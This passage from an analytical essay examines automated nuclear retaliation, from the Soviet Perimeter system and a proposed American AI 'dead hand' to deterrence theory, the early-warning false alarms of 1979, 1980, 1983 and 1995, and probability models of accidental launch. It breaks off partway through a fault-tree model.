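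The command rockets almost certainly existed, since every account includes them and the 1984 test used one. The fully automatic trigger is much more doubtful. Surikov's testimony carries weight because he was admitting that his own project had failed. *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (Sovietologist blog, 2009) quotes the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig, who also concluded that the Soviet Union never built an automatic machine. But these are recollections, and Danilevich's is inconsistent, since earlier in the same interview he described missiles that launched after seismic sensors registered a massive strike.

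Perimeter may still be in service. ABC News reported in 2009 that it was in place at a lower level of alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Lowther and McGiffin cite a more recent interview in which a former commander of Russia's missile forces said it was functioning and had been improved.

Danilevich's fear of an accident is the main objection to any such system. One event could satisfy all of Perimeter's conditions, so they are not independent checks. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, might produce the light, radiation and pressure and also cut the link to the General Staff. If there were officers in the bunker, they would have been the only people left to ask what had happened.

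Danilevich also thought the Soviet Union could get the same benefit more safely by keeping mobile missiles and submarines that an attacker could hardly destroy, and several command posts able to order a launch. Planners believed a tenth of the original force would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage.

### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They wrote that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

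They also considered three alternatives:

- The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It would then have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before it responded.
- It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and adopt a policy of striking first when an attack looked imminent. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values".
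- It could place missiles close to its rivals' borders, so that they had as little time as the United States, in the hope of forcing them to negotiate.

Unlike Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the American AI system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would launch on warning, with no person to catch a false alarm, and every problem of thresholds and rare events would apply to it. A missile that arrives in six minutes would make these problems worse because the software would have less data to judge.

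Lowther and McGiffin concede that nobody can learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go. They expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the United States chooses. O'Brien (2019) replied a month later in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

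Short warning time is also a weaker argument for automation than it seems. It threatens the president's ability to give an order, but it does not by itself threaten submarines at sea. If the submarines survive, the problem is getting them a valid order after an attack. Extra communications or a clear line of succession could help with that without letting software start a war.

### Threats that leave something to chance

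Automation could also help a state make threats that nobody would otherwise believe. If a state's rival can retaliate after any attack, using nuclear weapons against that rival would be close to suicidal, and the rival knows this. So the rival may believe that the state would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its cities, but doubt that the state would start a nuclear war over a smaller issue.

The Soviet Union announced that it would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with its full force. Danilevich later said that this was for political and propaganda purposes, and that in reality the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

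The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can make a nuclear threat credible through *brinkmanship*, the deliberate creation of a risk that neither side fully controls. The leader only has to convince a rival that the crisis might get out of hand, not that he would choose nuclear war. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

Suppose a state would gain 10 by seizing some territory and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should hold back only if it thinks the seizure carries more than a 1% chance of war. If it is certain that the other side's leader would never choose war, that chance is zero and the other side's nuclear threat fails. If the other side puts its forces on high alert, and the danger of a mistake or an unauthorised launch raises the chance to 2%, the expected loss is 20 and the seizure is no longer worthwhile. But the other side runs the same risk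 of war, and if it makes its forces safer and the risk falls below 1%, it no longer deters the seizure.

Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to automated launch. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this *tying hands*. Leaders can partly tie their hands by making a public threat, putting forces on alert or giving junior officers authority to launch, but a person must still choose to fire. A computer programmed to launch when an enemy crosses a line would do so however disastrous the result. Their survey experiments on British legislators and members of the public gave this theory some, though inconsistent, support.

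In principle, a perfect machine would be safer than a general increase in the risk of war. If it fired only when the enemy crossed a line, and the enemy knew exactly where that line was, the enemy would stay behind it and there would be no war. Real machines are more dangerous because the enemy may misjudge the line or think the threat is a bluff, and because the sensors may report a crossing that did not happen. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could itself make the enemy back down. A leader who wants leverage may therefore have less reason to make the machine reliable.

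An enemy would also have to believe that the machine is real and switched on, which is hard for outsiders to check because the software is secret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could stage a test, or announce the system publicly and put its reputation at stake. They add that the enemy need not be certain, because even a small chance that the machine is real raises the risk of defying it. That is true, but an enemy that wrongly assumes the machine is a bluff will cross the line and start the war that the machine was supposed to prevent. A hidden override would let the leader stop a mistaken launch, but an enemy that suspected there was one would have less reason to give way.

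The theory applies to attackers as well as defenders. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an invader could use an automated threat to keep others from helping its victim. If both sides commit themselves to automated responses, neither can back down.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling also explained how two sides that want peace can frighten each other into war. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot. Each also knows that the other has the same fear, which is a further reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*.

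Fear of attack becomes a reason to strike first when the attack seems likely enough. Suppose a country's loss would be 100 if it were struck first, 60 if it struck first, because the rival could still retaliate, and zero if neither side struck. If the country waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival will strike, so waiting is better as long as that chance is below 60%. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

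| Situation | Cost of striking first | Waiting is better while the rival's chance of striking is below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 60% |
| AI tracking exposes more of the rival's forces | 30 | 30% |
| The rival's forces survive well | 90 | 90% |

AI tracking of a rival's weapons lowers the probability of attack at which a country's leaders have a reason to strike first, because the country could destroy more of those weapons and suffer less retaliation. If an intelligence report convinced the leaders that there was a 50% chance of an attack, they would have a reason to strike, whereas without the tracking they would have had a reason to wait.

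Even if the rival has bought nothing, it now has more to lose from being struck first, because less of its force would survive to hit back. If that loss rises from 100 to 120, while the loss from striking first stays at 60, the rival's limit falls from 60% to 50%. The rival also has grounds to think an attack more likely, because it knows that the first country's limit has dropped to 30%. When the first country realises this, it must raise its own estimate of the chance of attack, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

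Korobushin's memories show how such fears can grow. He was convinced that nobody on the Soviet side could have started a nuclear war and that the United States was willing and able to strike first. He told Hines et al. that when his colleagues saw that American missile silos had less protection than Soviet ones, they assumed that the missiles were meant for a first strike. An American who learned of the preference for pre-emption that Surikov described could have drawn the same conclusion about the Soviet Union.

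Lowther and McGiffin's idea of placing missiles near a rival's borders carries the same danger. They credit that kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It may have helped, but it also made Soviet officials expect war for several years. Vitalii Kataev recalled in the interview with Korobushin that the Communist Party's defence department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

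The example simplifies a great deal. Leaders do not know the chance of an attack, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the result of the calculation. The harm from striking first may also be close to 100 already. Danilevich said that by the 1970s Soviet planners saw no hope of surviving a nuclear exchange, and that by the 1980s they had concluded their own strike would destroy them even without retaliation. For countries with very large arsenals, then, tracking would have to improve greatly before striking first looked attractive.

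### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its whole force may find automatic retaliation worth the danger, while one that knows its submarines will survive has little reason to risk an unreliable machine to save a few seconds. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats have an additional motive, because automation makes them less dependent on people who might disobey orders or join a coup.

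Horowitz also doubts that most militaries would automate recklessly. He asks why a government would want to let software run its early warning alone, as critics often assume it would. Leaders like to keep control over escalation, and the difficulty of proving that AI is safe already slows its adoption by the US military. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command said that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception, with its plans for Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead.

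This is consistent with the theory of tying hands, which Horowitz helped to develop, though the two seem to conflict. Giving up control can make a threat convincing because most leaders would hate to do it. If they did it easily, a rival would learn little about their resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this reluctance may keep many leaders from trying.

The Soviet record supports part of the thesis, since fear of decapitation led engineers to design an automatic trigger. Yet if Surikov is right, Akhromeev rejected the trigger in 1984 or later, while the fear was still strong, so military caution mattered even in a state that felt vulnerable. This is only one case, and it rests on disputed memories.

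A more serious problem is that AI can change the confidence on which the thesis depends. Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while software combined the images with other intelligence almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom could report submarines as they passed. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to train software to outperform people at tracking tasks. A state that is cautious with its own nuclear command could therefore still push a rival towards risky automation by getting better at finding that rival's weapons.

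An attacker that finds a mobile missile launcher may still fail to destroy it. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. The attacker would have to follow every launcher at once and keep sending its weapons new target locations, while the defender tried to hide. Underwater drones searching for submarines have little power and cannot communicate easily, and Horowitz notes that covering even the known passages would take an enormous number of sensors.

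The size of the arsenal also matters. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each launcher, it would have about a 0.6% chance of destroying all of an arsenal of 100, and five would survive on average. With 20 launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 36%. Tracking is therefore most threatening to the small nuclear powers that, on Horowitz's account, are already the most tempted to automate. A government that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed has the same incentive to act early as one whose launchers really are.

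Faster conventional war could create similar pressure. If AI lets armies find targets and coordinate attacks much more quickly, a government might fear losing before it had time to make a considered nuclear decision. Horowitz thinks this fear could encourage it to adopt launch on warning, or to give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, which strategists call *pre-delegation*. According to Blair, American commanders had such permission from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, which they could use if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

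Horowitz answers that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and that even a quick defeat need not disable their nuclear forces. This argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, because a conventional attack could then cut off the nuclear forces too. It is also weaker for nuclear weapons that an advancing army might capture. Kataev thought that NATO would have had to fire its Pershing II missiles if Soviet-led forces were about to overrun them. Korobushin, however, told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union planned for its own silo crews to blow up their missiles instead of launching them if enemy troops came close.

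## The record of early-warning false alarms

We have to learn from past cases, not from theories of deterrence, how often warning systems go wrong and what people do when that happens. The best evidence comes from declassified American papers. The Soviet and Russian evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from officers describing alarms they had dealt with years earlier.

### What the counts include

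The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, published yearly totals from NORAD for 1977 to 1984. In those eight years, US officers held 20,784 routine missile display conferences. They held another 1,152 conferences, nearly three a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. The yearly number of these threat evaluations rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, then fell to 153 in 1984.

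Writers sometimes call every display conference a false alarm, which greatly exaggerates the problem. These conferences were calls among duty officers at four command posts, and the routine ones dealt with matters such as harmless launches or changes to the sensors.

A threat assessment conference was more serious than a display conference. It brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could trigger protective steps such as sending up an airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats from January 1979 to June 1980, but only four threat assessment conferences. A missile attack conference, the highest level, which included the president, had never taken place.

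The GAO, Congress's auditor, listed a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research project that reconstructed the June alarms from declassified documents, considers that listing a mistake. The other four in eighteen months were not unusually many. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, reported in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that a computer mistake at a radar station had led to a seven-minute threat assessment call on 21 June 1978, already the third that year.

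The four conferences of 1979 and 1980 had different causes. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles that a submarine crew had fired in training, but the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in computers and communications equipment while the sensors were working properly.

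NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment of this kind might send false information two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980, so the long series of conference counts provides very little information about the type of fault that caused the two most serious American alarms.

### Four alarms compared

| | NORAD, November 1979 | NORAD, June 1980 | Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Norwegian rocket, January 1995 |
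|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Test data entered the live warning display | A faulty chip corrupted messages to other command posts | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | Notice of a research launch did not reach the radar crew |
| What the screens showed | A mass attack | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | One missile, then four more | One missile, resembling a launch from a US submarine |
| Time before apparent impact | Under 15 minutes for the nearest missiles | Under 15 minutes for the nearest missiles | About 30 minutes | Perhaps 10 minutes |
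| What exposed the error | Live sensors showed no attack | Live sensors showed no attack, and command posts had different numbers | The attack was implausibly small, and radar later found nothing | The rocket flew away from Russia |
| Military steps | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started engines and a command aircraft took off | None known | The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase |
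| Later repair | A separate test centre | A new message format and checks on outgoing warnings | New software and a cross-check with another satellite | Better procedures for passing on launch notices |

### NORAD's test data, 1979

The cause of the false alarm at NORAD on 9 November 1979 is uncertain. The usual account is that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow transferred a simulated attack to the live display. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

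Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the fullest account of how officers caught the error. Odom (1979) forwarded it to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing, and the satellites did not confirm the launches. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and the Pentagon's command centre received some sensor data directly, and officers there noticed the contradictions within a minute. According to Brown, they conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

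This account weakens Lin's argument that the 1979 data would have fooled an AI that integrated every warning sensor. The argument would hold if the test data had replaced every feed, but they had not. A program that read the satellite and radar data directly could have rejected the alarm, but one that received only NORAD's processed picture could not have. The officers could reject the alarm without special insight into Soviet intentions because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty display.

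Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, and a secret State Department briefing for NATO allies, *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), repeated this. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but the documents from the time are probably more reliable on this point than an article written forty years later.

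The White House was only partly reassured. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* records Carter's handwritten reply that the alarm was "a serious mistake" and that Brown should have told him immediately. Brzezinski's deputy complained that it was impossible to tell from Brown's memorandum what had happened. NORAD began giving advance warning before connecting test computers to the live system, and later moved software testing to a separate centre that cost $16 million.

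### NORAD's faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980 a chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, points out that the messages lacked the standard checks for transmission errors. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

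The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another command post's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces gives this sequence for the night of 3 June, though the documents disagree on some details:

- **2:25 a.m.** SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later.
- **2:27** SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
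- **2:28** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack.
- **2:31** SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:39** The Pentagon's screen now shows missiles too, and its duty officer calls a display conference.
- **2:40** NORAD assesses the information as false.
- **2:49** The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference.
- **2:51** Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
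- **2:54** NORAD formally declares that there is no attack, and the conference ends three minutes later.

The decision to call the higher conference at 2:49 is hard to explain, because by then everyone reportedly thought the data were false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the officer called it to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces argues that this explanation is far too generous, because the officers followed their checklists even though direct sensor data showed no attack, and gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers.

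The events of 6 June support this criticism. NORAD was running the same equipment that day to try to reproduce the fault, and had installed a program to catch it. The program failed, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17, according to Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

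Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained why SAC reacted so quickly. In the 1950s and 1960s, it had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Missile warning had since improved enough for SAC to keep them all on the ground, on the assumption that crews could take off in time. This made routine operations safer because nuclear weapons no longer circled overhead, but it also meant that SAC had to raise its alert at the first indication of attack, however unlikely.

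An AI system would have needed little knowledge to reject these alarms, since a simple program could have checked the sensors and noticed that the numbers were changing in ways they would not in a missile attack. Officers found the mismatch between command posts by talking to one another. After June, NORAD changed the filler message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

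AI could also have made the alarm harder to dismiss. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* presents a hypothetical case in which a sophisticated algorithm's assessment replaces the random numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the algorithm had reached its conclusion.

### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data, told his superiors it was a false alarm. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he later said he had defied protocol by refusing to pass on the alert. Other accounts suggest that the computer had already sent the signal to higher headquarters, and that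 Petrov's job was to judge whether it was genuine.

In interviews from the 1990s onwards, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Operators watching the satellite's images could not see the missiles. He also admitted that he had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. Ground radar found nothing when the missiles should have come into view. Soviet investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellite.

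The warning system reported an attack where Petrov did not, but its designers had not programmed it with what he knew. A program can easily account for the fact that a five-missile attack is unlikely by assigning a low prior probability to small strikes. Software can also calculate where the sun is and lower its confidence when the satellite looks towards bright reflections. A modern system that recognised an unfamiliar viewing angle might have rejected the alarm more confidently than Petrov did, although one trained only on simulated attacks and ordinary sunlight might have reported an attack with high confidence.

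Petrov's main argument was that a real first strike would involve more missiles, and it worked because the false attack was small. The false attacks on American screens in 1979 and 1980 involved hundreds or thousands of missiles, so an officer who relied only on the size of the attack would have had more reason to believe them. A small attack could also be real, since an enemy could fire a few missiles first to destroy the leadership. Radar confirmation does not depend on assumptions about the size of an attack, but it comes later than a satellite warning.

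Other officers have rejected alarms by looking beyond a single sensor. Borning describes how, on 5 October 1960, a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive missile attack with 99.9% certainty. In a widely repeated account, a senior NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, and learned that he was in New York. To reach the same judgement, a program would need data on Khrushchev's location and would have to infer that a leader was unlikely to attack a country he was visiting.

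On 3 October 1979 an American officer made a judgement similar to Petrov's. A West Coast radar reported with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought both Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Odom noted that the officer could have connected the president at once, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

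### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks before, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew. On radar the rocket resembled a missile that an American submarine might fire from the Norwegian Sea, perhaps to disable Russian radars before a larger attack. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes Russian officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

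Many writers call the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident one of the closest approaches to nuclear war. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, argued in 1997 that the danger was exaggerated and that the Russian system had largely worked as intended. Yeltsin, who said he had used his nuclear briefcase, also had a political reason to look in command, since his army was fighting a difficult war in Chechnya. His statement supports the claim that the warning went unusually high up the chain of command, but it does not show that he considered launching missiles.

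This is the incident in which software would most obviously have helped. The launch notice gave the place and the possible dates, so a program that checked new radar tracks against such notices could have alerted the crew to the match almost immediately. But if nobody had given the program the notice, it would have had the same problem as the crew. Without the notice, it took a few more minutes of tracking to settle the question, and a system that reported earlier would have had less tracking data.

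### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

Intelligence officers can serve as a warning system, as satellites and radars do. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered Soviet officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, in a programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov said the main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations. He stressed the danger of missing an attack, but in the published passage he did not describe a false alarm as comparably harmful.

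Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of Moscow's instructions. Officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, watch for unusual activity at blood banks, and follow the movements of officials who would help decide on an attack. By the mid-1980s, according to East German intelligence files, the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators. Lights on late at a ministry could mean secret war planning or routine cleaning, and the KGB had no real case of a NATO country preparing for nuclear war from which to learn how useful any indicator was.

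The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 report. The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data into a score for the Soviet Union, with the United States fixed at 100. Supposedly, a score of 60 or 70 meant the Soviet Union was safe, and a score below 40 meant it was dangerously weak. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

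The model's score was a poor proxy for the risk of attack. A weak Soviet economy could lower it even if no one in Washington had changed their mind about war. Because the Soviet Union really was falling behind, the model could make an American attack look more likely to Soviet leaders.

Gordievsky said that his colleagues in London mostly did not believe an attack was coming. But they sent alarming information because Moscow had asked for it and might criticise an office that found none. Moscow then treated their reports as confirmation of its fears and asked for more. Similar reports from several capitals could look like independent evidence even though they all answered the same questionnaire. Software that merged the reports could have discounted them correctly only if its data had included the fact that the officers who wrote them did not believe them.

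Gordievsky is the main source for this, and he had an interest in showing that his secret work mattered. The KGB documents he brought out support his description of the indicators better than his account of his colleagues' private doubts.

### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

In November 1983, NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to practise its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tension was already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its offices abroad during the exercise, reporting an alert at American bases and asking for further signs of an attack.

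The main evidence that the danger was serious is what Soviet forces did. Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, wrote that photographs on 9 November showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert at an East German base, after a week in which Soviet aircraft had stopped flying (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*). The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015). The historian Nate Jones, who helped get the board's report released, also considers the danger real.

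Some analysts and historians doubt that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, made Soviet leaders fear an imminent war. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 described the Soviet reaction as elaborate but concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise, and that RYAN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was still too undeveloped in 1983 to cause a war scare. The historian Mark Kramer found no sign that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, had discussed the exercise at the time. However, the National Security Archive has published high-level warnings from that autumn about the risk of war from NATO exercises.

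Some Soviet commanders took the exercise seriously enough to arm aircraft, but a cautious commander might do that during any large enemy exercise, so it does not show that the country's leaders expected an attack within days. No published document shows Soviet leaders preparing to strike first. The evidence for real fear in parts of the Soviet system is stronger than the evidence for a near-launch.

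The Soviet Union also had human sources with better information than RYAN's indicators, such as the number of lighted windows. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said that he reported no preparations for an attack. If that is right, an AI system would have needed access to his reports and a reason to trust them over the indicators. People had the same problem, and the programme gave them an incentive to choose the alarming evidence.

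Perroots, who had evidence of unusual Soviet activity, did not recommend raising the American alert. The advisory board thought he and his colleagues had made the right choice by instinct, because they had no guidance about Soviet fears. A warning program that treated armed Soviet aircraft as a threat might have recommended raising the alert. Soviet officers could then have taken the American response as further evidence of an attack.

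Borning thought the main danger of false alarms in a crisis was a chain reaction in which each side raised its readiness in response to the other. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness after the alarm of 3 June 1980, but they would not rule out that a future alarm could start such a chain reaction. An assistant secretary of defence said "I'm going to duck that question" when asked about it at a news conference.

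### Near misses and caught errors

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with US nuclear weapons, pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that all of these cases can be used to support opposite conclusions. When people catch an error, officials can present it as proof that the safeguards work, while critics can present it as proof that the system keeps producing dangerous errors and was lucky this time.

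In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the alarm offered "considerable reassurance", because people had behaved responsibly and separate sources of data had exposed the mistake. Seven months later he wrote that new alarms had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers, though he still trusted the human safeguards. In a State Department note (1979), the adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them.

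Counting the safeguards that remained when people caught each error makes the two readings easier to compare. In 1979 and 1980, no sensor had reported an attack and no president had joined a conference. In 1983, the Soviet Union still had its radars and several layers of command. By this measure, Hart and Goldwater were right that the United States was not close to unleashing nuclear war during the June 1980 alarms.

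But this count assumes that the remaining safeguards would have worked as well in a crisis. Sagan argued that the same alarms could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Barrett and colleagues account for this by treating an unresolved display conference during a US-Russian crisis as if it were a threat assessment conference. None of the four alarms came during such a crisis, so they don't show how well the safeguards would have worked in one. Relations were bad in September 1983, but neither side was preparing for an immediate war.

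Engineers addressed the faults of 1979 and 1980 with a new test centre and message format, but the system went on producing other faults. In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD's computers were still reporting false events.

Accounts of these incidents can also be wrong. In one by Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning in November 1979 to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits better because SAC's screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 between two and three that morning. A seven-month mistake in the best-known American story is a reason for caution about Petrov's, which depends largely on his own memory and that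 of a few colleagues.

Secrecy makes the number of alarms uncertain as well. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until the National Security Archive published Brown's memorandum three decades later. Borning looked for similar failures in the Soviet warning system in 1987 but could not establish whether there had been any, even though Petrov's alarm had happened more than three years earlier.

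## Risk models and the debate over alert postures

No recorded false alarm has led to a launch, so analysts cannot calculate the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear war by counting past wars. Instead, they break the path from a false alarm to a launch into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. The results are very uncertain, but they help analysts compare launch policies and see where AI could raise or lower the risk.

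### Two ways a launch policy can fail

*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) applies reliability analysis to US nuclear command, using methods with which engineers predict how complex equipment will fail. It compares four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. Launch on impact means riding out the attack, while the other three allow an earlier launch on less evidence.

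For each policy, they calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States could not respond to a real attack. Their model included the sensors, computers and communication links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised launch, and a rough estimate of how many weapons would survive. They then examined how both probabilities change when a country moves from launching on impact to launching earlier.

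Launching earlier gets missiles away before an attack can destroy them, but it relies more heavily on the warning equipment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the United States has a 10% chance of being unable to respond if it waits for impact, but only 2% if it launches on warning. Launch on warning then prevents, on average, one failure to respond every 12,500 years. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a failure to respond, the policy is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one mistaken launch in that time.

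This calculation assumes that attacks are equally likely under both policies, which supporters of launch on warning dispute. They think an enemy who saw a better chance of escaping retaliation would be more willing to attack. If waiting for impact raised the rate of attack from once in 1,000 years to once in 900, it would add one nuclear attack every 9,000 years, which would outweigh one mistaken launch every 12,500 years. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the two sides can disagree about the policy even if they agree on every fact about the equipment.

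### What a second sensor is worth

In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, estimated how much the risk depends on waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack. Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, or about one serious false alarm a year. If a president were willing to launch on evidence from one kind of sensor, the average time before an accidental war could be as short as a year. Marsh called this a lower bound because the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

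If the president insisted on evidence from both satellites and radar, two false alarms would have to overlap. Marsh allowed 30 minutes for the missile's flight and three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the second alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this is about one in 19,467. The average wait therefore rises from one year to at least 19,467 years.

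The longer wait depends on Marsh's assumption that false alarms are independent. If a shared fault made both kinds of sensor falsely show an attack once a century, the average wait would be less than 100 years, no matter how rarely independent alarms coincided.

### From alarms to an annual probability

Barrett and colleagues built a broader model, covering both the United States and Russia. It takes the form of a *fault tree*, a diagram with the accident at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath. Where several events must all happen, their probabilities multiply. The core of the model is this product:

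*mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that an alarm is believed × chance that leaders launch*

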